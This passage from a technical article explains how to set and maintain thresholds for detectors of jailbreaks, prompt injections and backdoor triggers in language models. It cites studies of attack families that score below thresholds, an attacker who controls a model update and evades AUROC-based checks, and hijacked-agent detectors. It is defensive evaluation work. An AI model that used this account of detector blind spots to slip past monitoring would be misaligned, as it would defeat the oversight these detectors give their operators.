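| OLMo-2-7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 2 | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it averages the ratios from the individual divisions. At 2,000 requests a day, the company would get about 300 false alarms instead of 20. In the last row, users would notice nothing, but the detector would miss about 63% of harmful prompts instead of 26%.

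Shire and Kim say they can't attribute the difference in counts between the phases to the kind of update, because the prompt format also changed. Nearly all the first-phase updates turned a base model into an instruct model, and they ran the probe on plain prompts. Most second-phase updates started from an instruct model, and they ran the probe on prompts in the model's chat format. They also chose the first-phase updates without a written rule, but chose the second-phase ones by a rule fixed in advance.

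Both second-phase updates that doubled the rate also changed the text the model received. When Shire and Kim took the activations from the last position in the formatted prompt, instead of averaging over the user's message, no second-phase rate doubled and three fell by at least half. That test also chose a new layer for each probe, so the position may not be the only cause. The second phase's result of three in nine is probably the better guide to how often an update moves a threshold this far, but it is based on only nine cases.

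### Why AUROC does not show the change

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 cases. It depends only on how inputs rank against each other, and an update can shift all the scores while barely changing their order.

In the five-input example from the first section, the clean inputs scored 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the malicious ones scored 0.5 and 0.9, and the threshold was 0.6. Suppose an update adds 0.2 to every score. The clean inputs now score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the malicious ones 0.7 and 1.1. The order is the same, so the AUROC is still 5/6, but the false-positive rate rises from 0 to 1/3 and the detection rate from 1/2 to 1. If the update instead subtracts 0.4 from every score, the AUROC is again 5/6, but the detector flags nothing.

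The same thing happens with the normally distributed scores used earlier. With a threshold of 2.33, the false-positive rate is 1% and the detection rate is 75%. Lowering every score by one standard deviation cuts these rates to 0.04% and 37%, much like the Mistral update in the last row of the table.

A company that tests its detector by AUROC after each update would therefore miss most of these failures. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. By those criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 probes was stale.

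Duan's own results are also about ranking. Across 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases after quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is clearly the riskier change for ranking, but the 2% figure doesn't show that the old threshold still works after quantisation.

The size of an update is no better as a guide. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on several datasets. After only 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection about safe answers, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times the target. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, it was 1.6 times. Further training didn't increase the error. (They trained each version only once, so another run might give different figures.)

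The company also needs to do the check when the new model's activations are similar to the old model's. Between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, the false-positive rate tripled even though a standard measure of similarity between activations never fell below 0.993 out of 1. Conversely, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that in models trained on a stronger model's outputs, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC changed by only about 0.01.

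### Scoring the clean samples again

It is more reliable to measure the false-positive rate directly, which needs no new labels:

1. Keep the clean inputs themselves. Their old scores alone are no use for this, because the new model has to process the inputs again.
2. After every update, run them through the new model and the detector, in the same format as live inputs.
3. Count how many exceed the threshold.
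4. Compare the count with the number expected at the target rate.

This check uses the same inputs each time, so a jump in the count means that the model, the detector or the input format has changed. If the number of flags on live traffic jumps while this count stays the same, the more likely cause is a change in users' inputs. A company that uses a model through an outside service may not be told about updates, so it should also run the check on a schedule, perhaps weekly.

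If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance that exactly m of n fresh clean samples exceed the threshold is

C(n, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

At a rate of 1%, the company should expect two flags among 200 samples, with a 13% chance of none and a 5% chance of five or more. With 1,000 samples it should expect ten, and the count will be between 4 and 17 about 98% of the time.

Bank regulators use this formula too. A bank estimates a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days, and supervisors count the days it did so, called exceptions, over 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that no single cut-off works well. Rejecting every model with five or more exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 12.8% of models with a true exception rate of 3%. The Committee therefore uses three zones. Supervisors accept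 up to four exceptions, seek more information for five to nine, and treat ten or more as almost certain proof of a bad model.

The next table shows the company's check with zones drawn by the Committee's rule. The last three columns give the chance that the count reaches at least the middle zone.

| Clean samples | Expected count | Change likely from | Change almost certain from | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% |
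|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5% | 37% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 24 | 8% | 90% | over 99.9% |

With 200 samples, the company would almost certainly notice a rise to 5% but would usually miss a doubling. If the result falls in the middle zone, the company should score more clean samples before drawing a conclusion.

A small set is much worse at revealing a fall in the flag rate than a rise. Even if the detector had stopped flagging anything, a count of 0 in 200 would be weak evidence, because a detector with the correct rate produces that count 13% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it would flag three or fewer only 1% of the time, so a count that low is a useful warning.

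These figures assume samples that the company didn't use to set the threshold. If it scores the same 200 again, it already knows how many exceeded the threshold before the update. If two did, an update that changed no scores would leave the count at two. The count therefore usually varies less than the formula predicts, and a rise to five is somewhat stronger evidence than it would be with new samples.

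### Estimating the rate from all the scores

The count uses only which side of the threshold each score falls on. Shire and Kim also tested an estimate that uses every score. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores before the update, μ₁ and σ₁ the same after it, and T the threshold. If Q(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean, the estimated change is

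Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀).

Suppose clean scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before an update, and the threshold is 2.33. After the update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The threshold is now only 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%, a ratio of 6.4. The check raises an alarm if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. An error in the assumed shape of the score distribution affects both estimated rates, so it may partly cancel out in the ratio.

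The standard deviation matters as well as the mean. Changes in both together predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 second-phase cases, compared with 73% for the change in the mean alone.

To compare the checks, Shire and Kim treated each layer of the first-phase models as a separate case, which gave 156 cases. They called a case damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

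| Check on the stored prompts | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count above the threshold, before and after | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

The estimate and the count did about equally well with 1,000 clean prompts. With 200, the estimate better distinguished damaged cases from undamaged ones, so the company in the running example should use both. But the estimate can give false alarms when scores fall. In a simulation that moved every score up or down by a fixed amount, it cleared only 57% of undamaged cases, and most of its false alarms came from downward moves.

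The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm in almost half of the undamaged cases. For example, an update might move typical clean scores from 0.10 to 0.15 but leave the highest ones unchanged. The test will detect this shift, even though the same clean inputs exceed the threshold as before. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) makes a similar point about models for tabular data. An alarm is useful only if it tracks the harm a change causes, and some of the standard tests in the paper's comparison went off whether or not the change was harmful.

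### Resetting the threshold

Once the company has rescored its clean samples, it can reset the threshold by sorting the new scores and choosing a rank as before. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts and with 1,000 fresh ones from the same source. In all nine first-phase cases, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. A single reset is less exact than these averages, since with 1,000 samples and a 1% target, the true false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

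Setting the new threshold so that 1% of the clean scores fall at or above it gives no guarantee for a single clean set. To get one, a company can apply the exact sum of Tong and colleagues to the new scores. The old scores can't provide that guarantee because they come from a model that is no longer in use, so it makes sense to reset the threshold after every update, even when the count looks normal. If the count has jumped, the company should look for the cause before resetting, since the new version may have a broken prompt format that a reset would hide.

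Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the old detection rate. In the Mistral case with the largest rise, the detection rate was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold, and 35.1% after the reset. The extra detections under the old threshold came with a 15% false-positive rate.

The stored samples also have to stay out of the model's training data, or the model may treat them differently from new inputs. Shire and Kim tried to remove their test prompts from one of their fine-tuning datasets, but checked only the first message of each conversation. Later messages in 810 of the 6,400 conversations still contained test prompts.

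Some services use several thresholds on one score, for example to block inputs at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and send them to a reviewer at 1%. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) converts raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 means a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.5 means 0.1%. With each new model, the service recalculates the conversion from clean samples, and the systems that use the score keep their old thresholds. In a test on credit card transactions with a single model and about 60,000 clean samples, the method gave rates of 1.02% and 0.1005% for those two targets. A small clean set can't match that accuracy. By Berlin's rule of thumb, a service needs about 1,600 samples for a 1% target and 16,000 for a 0.1% target to keep the error within half of the target.

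Duan instead recommends realignment, which means training a conversion from the new model's activations back to the old model's. This repaired the AUROC of all 111 probes that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried two kinds of conversion, one left the false-positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and the other did so in 13 of 27. A company that realigns its detector still has to check the threshold.

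A company can reset the threshold on unlabelled live traffic without keeping or checking any clean samples, but the new threshold can miss most harmful prompts if their share of traffic has risen. The company measures what share of traffic exceeded the old threshold and chooses a new one that flags the same share. When 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update, this gave 0.98 to 1.09 times the target rate. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the detection rate fell to between 20% and 32%, and when the share rose to 25%, the detection rate fell below 7%. The harmful prompts push the threshold up, as they do with the self-adjusting threshold in the previous section.

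### Protecting the stored samples

Anyone who tampers with even a small share of the stored samples can disable detection when the threshold is next reset. Accidental contamination usually does less damage, but many precautions help with both.

The company should record where each sample came from, when it arrived and who checked it. It should let only one or two people change the set, and have a second person approve each change. It can also store a cryptographic hash of the file somewhere else. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, so checking it before each reset reveals an unauthorised edit. Hashes can also reveal accidental errors. Shire and Kim used them to find 15 bad copies among their stored files, some empty and some holding another file's contents, before they had used any of those copies in a result.

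The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025) gives similar advice for AI data in general. It recommends tracking the origin of data and using digital signatures to authenticate revisions. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* also lists access controls among the steps.

None of this shows whether the detector still catches attacks. To check that, the company needs to run a small set of labelled malicious inputs through the detector before and after each update and each reset. A sharp fall in the number flagged is a clear warning, but the company shouldn't use these inputs to set the threshold. Published attacks are good enough for this test because it compares the detector only with its own earlier results. The test can't show whether the detector has become worse at catching inputs with a backdoor trigger that nobody knows about.

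Shire and Kim tested a check set of harmful prompts against an attacker who controls the model update. In three of five attempts, the attacker reduced detection of one of the three targeted kinds of harmful prompt without triggering either the AUROC criteria or the estimate from the mean and standard deviation. A check set with 47 to 99 harmful prompts of each kind revealed all three successful attempts. But Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker tried to evade it. The check also covers only the kinds of attack in the set, and works only while the attacker doesn't know which prompts the set contains.

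### What to record with each threshold

A threshold is just a number, and in a year's time nobody will remember which model it belonged to. The company should store these details with it:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and detector, and the layer the detector reads | Shows when a new check is due |
| Prompt format and any standing instructions to the model | Helps explain a jump when the model is the same |
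| Target rate, failure probability, number of clean samples and rank | Lets somebody else repeat the calculation |
| The threshold, and whether the detector flags scores equal to it | Prevents mistakes with tied scores |
| Source, dates, reviewers and hash of the clean set | Shows whether the samples are genuine and still suitable |
| Count above the threshold, and mean and standard deviation of the clean scores | Gives the next check something to compare with |
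| Number of malicious check inputs flagged | Shows whether detection has fallen |
| Date, and who approved the threshold | Gives later staff somebody to ask |

The company should add a new record at each reset and keep the old ones. If it keeps a threshold through several updates, it should compare each new count with both the previous count and the count from the day it set the threshold. Three updates that each raise the false-positive rate by 40% would bring it to 2.7 times the target, although no single update would come close to doubling it.

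## Malicious inputs that score below the threshold

A clean set can show that a threshold will flag about 1% of clean traffic, but not what share of attacks it will catch, which could be anywhere from none to nearly all.

### Why no detection rate follows from clean samples

Suppose the company's 200 clean samples score between 0.02 and 0.61, and it sets the threshold at 0.58. One attacker's inputs all score about 0.9 and another's all score about 0.3. The detector catches all of the first attacker's inputs and none of the second's. The clean samples are the same in both cases, so the company can't determine from them alone which attacker it faces. More clean samples wouldn't help, and under the maximum rule they tend to lower the detection rate.

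Xian and colleagues make the same point about backdoors. Without an assumption about the distribution of triggered inputs, nobody can prove anything about the detection rate. They then work out the best possible test under three assumptions:

- Clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ.
- The classifier is linear, so it chooses between two classes by the sign of θᵀx.
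- The trigger adds the same vector γ to every input. The defender knows the length of γ but not its direction.

Under these assumptions, they prove that only one γ fits a given backdoored classifier. The defender has the classifier, so it can work out γ and therefore how triggered inputs are distributed. The best score is then the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the input is with the trigger than without it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more triggered inputs at the same false-positive rate.

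Here the likelihood ratio ranks inputs in the same order as γᵀΣ⁻¹x. Dividing that by Δ = √(γᵀΣ⁻¹γ) gives clean scores a mean of 0 and triggered scores a mean of Δ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detection rate is therefore

Q(z − Δ),

where Q(z) is again the share of a normal distribution more than z standard deviations above its mean, and z is 2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate. If Δ is 3, the detection rate is 75%, as in the earlier normal example.

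That figure depends on the assumptions. If the real trigger shifts inputs in a direction that doesn't affect γᵀΣ⁻¹x, triggered and clean inputs have the same distribution of scores, and the detection rate falls to 1%.

The defender doesn't know γ, so Xian and colleagues use the distance from the clean mean, the score described in the section on collecting samples. It responds to shifts in every direction, but less strongly to any particular one. With 512 normally distributed features and the same Δ of 3, it would catch only about 2% of triggered inputs at a 1% false-positive rate, even if the defender knew the mean and covariance exactly. Real triggers seem to shift the features of trained networks much further. The distance score had an AUROC of at least 0.92 against all ten attacks on CIFAR10, but only 0.71 and 0.76 against two of the same attacks on traffic signs.

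### How a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

Tehabsim and colleagues tested their five jailbreak detectors on twelve families of attack. One family, SAA, adds an optimised ending to a fixed template. On Llama-2, the MTK detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA prompts, but it caught only 11.4% of them when the threshold was set on real users' prompts for a 5% target.

The false-positive rate at that threshold was 5.4%. The detector caught every SAA prompt at a slightly lower threshold, where the false-positive rate was 7.6%. In a test with 500 harmless prompts, these rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms.

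The jump occurs because about 89% of SAA prompts score in a narrow band, above at least 92.4% of harmless prompts but no higher than the top 5.4%. Scoring above that many harmless prompts is enough for a high AUROC, but the detection rate depends almost entirely on whether the threshold falls above or below the band. If the scores of both groups had followed normal distributions with equal spread and the same AUROC, the detector would have caught about 73% of the attacks at the first threshold and 79% at the second.

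The table shows MTK's results for five of the families, at thresholds set for a 5% target.

| Attack family | Llama-2: AUROC | Llama-2: detection rate | Mistral: AUROC | Mistral: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template and optimised ending) | 0.942 | 11.4% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu (translated request) | 0.902 | 3.4% | 0.958 | 68.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969 | 93.6% | 0.925 | 10.8% |
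| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 0.922 | 58.4% | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| PAIR (rewritten by another model) | 0.936 | 76.8% | 0.977 | 90.6% |

On Llama-2, PAIR has a slightly lower AUROC than SAA but nearly seven times the detection rate. A company that compared detectors only by AUROC would not see this difference.

The detection rate can also depend on which clean samples happen to be drawn. With 200 clean samples and a 5% target, about one clean set in 20 gives a true false-positive rate above 7.7%. A company with such a set would have more false alarms than it intended, but it would catch every SAA prompt on Llama-2, while most others would catch 11% or fewer.

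At a 1% target, all the detectors that use the model's internal computations missed most attacks. The linear probe on Llama-3 did best, catching an average of 41.6% over the twelve families. On the same model, MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%.

Windowed perplexity, the simple baseline, caught all SAA prompts on three of the four models at this target, while no internal detector caught more than 9.8% on any model. But windowed perplexity's average over all families was at most 17.1%, so it would make sense to run it alongside an internal detector. If the company sets each threshold for half of its target rate, the combined rate can't exceed the target, but each threshold then needs about twice as many clean samples.

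Changing the score to catch a known attack can make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA, then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, that average fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and SAA detection also fell, from 43.8% to 32.4%.

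### When a different threshold would help

A low detection rate can mean that the threshold is in the wrong place or that the scores don't separate attacks from clean inputs. Moving the threshold can fix only the first problem. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found examples of both among prompt injection detectors.

Biswas set the thresholds of three released detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, so that each flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts. Biswas then kept the thresholds fixed and varied the kind of attack. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed, with 95% intervals in brackets.

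| Attack | Number | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections typed as prompts | 263 | 54.8% (48.3–60.5) | 53.2% (46.8–59.3) | 83.7% (79.1–87.8) |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 60 | 65.0% (53.3–76.7) | 21.7% (11.7–33.3) | 90.0% (81.7–96.7) |
| Instructions in documents that change the model's output | 150 | 69.3% (62.0–76.7) | 69.3% (62.0–76.7) | 96.7% (93.3–99.3) |
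| Jailbreaks | 396 | 13.6% (10.4–16.9) | 1.0% (0.3–2.0) | 8.3% (5.8–11.4) |

The detectors missed more than half of the attacks in the first row, even though those attacks come from the same collection as the harmless prompts. The third row covers instructions such as answering in code or in another language. All three detectors did worst on these, possibly because the instructions contain nothing harmful in themselves.

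At the same thresholds, the three detectors also flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of 339 harmless prompts that contained words typical of injections. A company could therefore see far more false alarms than it planned for and still miss most attacks.

Resetting the thresholds on clean documents made the detectors miss more attacks. At the old threshold, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of clean documents, so reducing this to 1% required a much higher threshold. It then missed 99.3% of the output-changing instructions, and the two Prompt Guard detectors missed 96% and 100%. These detectors need a better score, because their AUROCs for these attacks were between 0.42 and 0.63, which means the scores barely separated attacks from clean documents or tended to be lower for the attacks.

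Biswas also asked a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether each input contained an injection, and used its probability of answering yes as the score. The model missed 80.5% of the output-changing instructions, but its AUROC was 0.909. It flagged only 0.1% of clean documents instead of 1%, so its threshold was too high for documents. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to the threshold. Lowering it should help, but as the SAA results show, a company can't tell from an AUROC of 0.909 how many attacks the model would catch while flagging 1% of clean documents.

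The detectors missed many injections that worked. Biswas ran the 210 document injections on Qwen2.5-7B with no other defence, and 41% of them succeeded. ProtectAI-v2 had missed 64% of the successful injections, the larger Prompt Guard detector had missed 60%, and the smaller one had missed 97%.

A company with only clean samples can check for false alarms but can't tell which of the two problems it has. It needs at least some examples of an attack to estimate the AUROC for that attack.

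### Estimating how many accepted inputs are malicious

Methods that bound the number of attacks that get through all need something more than clean samples. *SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a batch of unlabelled live traffic. If the batch contains more inputs with certain scores than expected from the clean set, the method treats the excess as malicious.

Let π be the share of the batch that is malicious and N the number of inputs in it. With higher scores again meaning more suspicious, the steps are:

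1. Give each input in the batch its ordinary p-value, based on the clean samples. About a tenth of clean inputs get a p-value above 0.9, because their scores are among the lowest.
2. Assume that no malicious input gets a p-value above 0.9. The clean share of the batch, 1 − π, is then the number of inputs with p-values above 0.9, divided by 0.1N.
3. Estimate how common each score s is among the clean samples, c(s), and in the whole batch, b(s).
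4. Estimate the probability that an input with score s is malicious as m(s) = 1 − (1 − π)c(s)/b(s).
5. Accept inputs in order, starting with the lowest m(s), for as long as the average m(s) of the accepted inputs stays within a chosen limit.

For example, if 80 of 1,000 inputs have p-values above 0.9, the estimated clean share is 80/100, or 80%, so about 200 inputs are malicious. For the last step, suppose five inputs have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60. The first four average 0.07 and all five average 0.176, so with a limit of 0.10, the method accepts the first four.

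The method rejects scores that are too common in the batch, which aren't always the highest ones. It could therefore in principle remove a cluster of attacks, such as the SAA prompts, that score just below an ordinary threshold.

Hu and colleagues control a quantity they call the false acceptance rate. They describe it as the share of backdoored inputs that the detector accepts, but their formula gives the share of accepted inputs that are backdoored. For example, if a batch has 800 clean and 200 backdoored inputs, and the detector accepts all the clean ones and 88 backdoored ones, then 9.9% of accepted inputs are backdoored. This meets a 10% limit under the formula, even though the detector accepted 44% of the backdoored inputs.

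The method was tested with a 10% limit on batches in which 20% of inputs were malicious, across 72 combinations of three language models, three text datasets, four backdoor attacks and two scores. Averaged over ten runs, the malicious share of accepted inputs ranged from 0% to 11.7% and exceeded 10% in 16 combinations. STRIP, with its usual kind of threshold, left the share between 18% and 20%, so it removed hardly any of the malicious inputs.

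However, the method no longer controls the false-positive rate. It usually accepted more than 80% of clean inputs, but in the worst case it accepted only 42.6%. That is a false-positive rate of 57.4%, which would be unacceptable with a target of 1%.

The assumption in the second step held well in these tests. In nearly all combinations, fewer than 1% of malicious inputs got p-values above 0.9, and the highest share was 6.4%. In simulations with normally distributed scores, the method stayed within the 10% limit when the two means were 1.5 standard deviations apart, but it accepted only 65% of clean inputs. When the means were half a standard deviation apart, 16.6% of accepted inputs were malicious.

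The guarantee also holds only in the limit, as both the clean set and the batch grow. The theorem's error term shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the sample size, even for the smoothest score distributions it covers, so halving the error term takes about 16 times as many samples. In one test with 500 clean samples and a batch of 500, the malicious share averaged 10.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points.

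Rare attacks are a worse problem for the company in the running example. If one of its 2,000 daily requests is malicious, it can accept everything and still meet any limit of 0.05% or more. To do better, it would have to estimate π very accurately. About 200 of the day's requests should have p-values above 0.9, but that count varies by chance by about 13 in either direction. The estimated number of clean requests is ten times that count, so it varies by about 130, and the company couldn't distinguish one attack a day from a hundred.

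A harmless change in traffic could also look like an attack. In the road-sign example, winter traffic would contain more high-scoring night photographs than expected from the summer clean set, and the method would treat the excess as malicious. The method suits services that process inputs in large batches, where attacks are likely to be common and the clean set closely matches the traffic.

### Setting the threshold on known attacks

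A company that has examples of attacks can use those instead of clean samples to set the threshold. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does this for jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. Its detector scores the conversation after each reply, before the user sees the reply, and ends the conversation if the score crosses the threshold.

The calculation is the same as for the average guarantee in the section on ranks, but with malicious conversations in place of clean ones. For each known malicious conversation, the company finds the highest score up to and including the first harmful reply. It then chooses the highest threshold that stops enough of these conversations in time. With 60 conversations and a 10% limit on missed attacks, it has to stop at least 55. If a new attack is exchangeable with the 60, it then gets through with a probability of at most 6/61, or 9.8%.

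As before, this is an average over many sets of known attacks. To have 95% confidence in the one set it has, the company could apply the exact sum of Tong and colleagues to independent malicious conversations. It would need at least 59 of these conversations to set a 5% limit on misses.

The known attacks must also stay out of the detector's training data. Training on an attack can raise its score, much as fitting a score to clean samples lowers their scores. The threshold would then be too high for new attacks of the same kind.

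If the threshold is set on attacks, nothing limits the false-positive rate. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) set thresholds that caught 80% of the attacks in their training data. If 2% of an agent's sessions were hijacked, one of their detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, would raise about 12 false alarms for every real attack it caught. Zhang and colleagues measured how many attacks succeeded when their best detector wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations. Between 3.4% and 12.5% of attacks written by a language model succeeded, compared with 47.2% of attacks by human testers on a model set up to comply easily. Even when the detector stopped 12.4% of the harmless conversations in the human testers' dataset, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. Limiting that share to 10% would mean accepting still more false alarms.

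The limit on missed attacks is guaranteed only for attacks like those used to set the threshold. Zhang and colleagues set thresholds with ten attack strategies and tested them on three others. The limit held in most cases but not all. They suggest hiring testers at random from a pool to attack the model. This makes the known attacks exchangeable with future attacks from the same pool, but real attackers don't come from that pool.

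This method is practical for jailbreaks because the company can pay people to write them. It is much less useful against a backdoor in a downloaded model. The company could plant triggers in its own copies of a similar model and measure how they score, but it has no reason to expect the unknown trigger to score the same way.

### What to report

A detection rate is useful only when reported with the kind of attack and the threshold. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which consists of outputs from an AI agent's tools. PIGuard's training data included BIPIA inputs, which probably explains much of the gap.

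Liu also found that detectors with few false alarms on one collection of agent tool outputs tended to have few on another. Detection rates on one collection were a much less reliable guide to detection rates on the other. A company can therefore learn more from someone else's false-alarm results than from their detection results, at least for similar inputs.

For each type of attack, the company should report how many inputs it tested, how many the detector flagged at the threshold in use, and an interval for the detection rate. If the detector flags a share r of m attacks, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for 95% confidence, is

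[r + z²/(2m) ± z√(r(1 − r)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.96.

Applied to the results of Tehabsim and colleagues for MTK on Llama-2, at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4%, it gives:

| Attack family | Tested | Flagged | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 500 | 468 | 93.6% | 91–95% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording by GPT-3.5) | 19 | 14 | 73.7% | 51–88% |
| nanoGCG (optimised ending) | 42 | 18 | 42.9% | 29–58% |
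| SAA | 500 | 57 | 11.4% | 9–14% |
| Zulu | 500 | 17 | 3.4% | 2–5% |

The 57% average over all twelve families does not describe any of these five well. It also depends on which attacks the testers happened to include, and attackers can choose to use only the ones that work.

The intervals are valid only if the tested attacks are independent, and they aren't always. All 500 SAA prompts made the same underlying request, so results on them are weak evidence about other requests. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 more prompts with different requests, and MTK caught 11.2% of those. The second result is better evidence than a narrow interval from the first set alone.

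A perfect result on a few attacks needs a confidence interval too. If the detector catches all 20 examples of one type, the company can be 95% confident only that the detector misses fewer than 13.9% of attacks of that type.

The company should report the false-positive rate on live clean traffic next to these results. Abbasi and colleagues found that 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents were malicious or abnormal. Attacks may be far rarer in live traffic, so readers need separate detection and false-positive rates to work out what share of flags will be correct.

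Attackers who know how a detector works can aim for scores below its threshold, so detection rates measured on published attacks are best read as upper bounds. The table should also list attack types that the company hasn't tested, with "not tested" in place of a detection rate. The unknown trigger in a downloaded classifier would get this entry, however well the detector does on the other rows.
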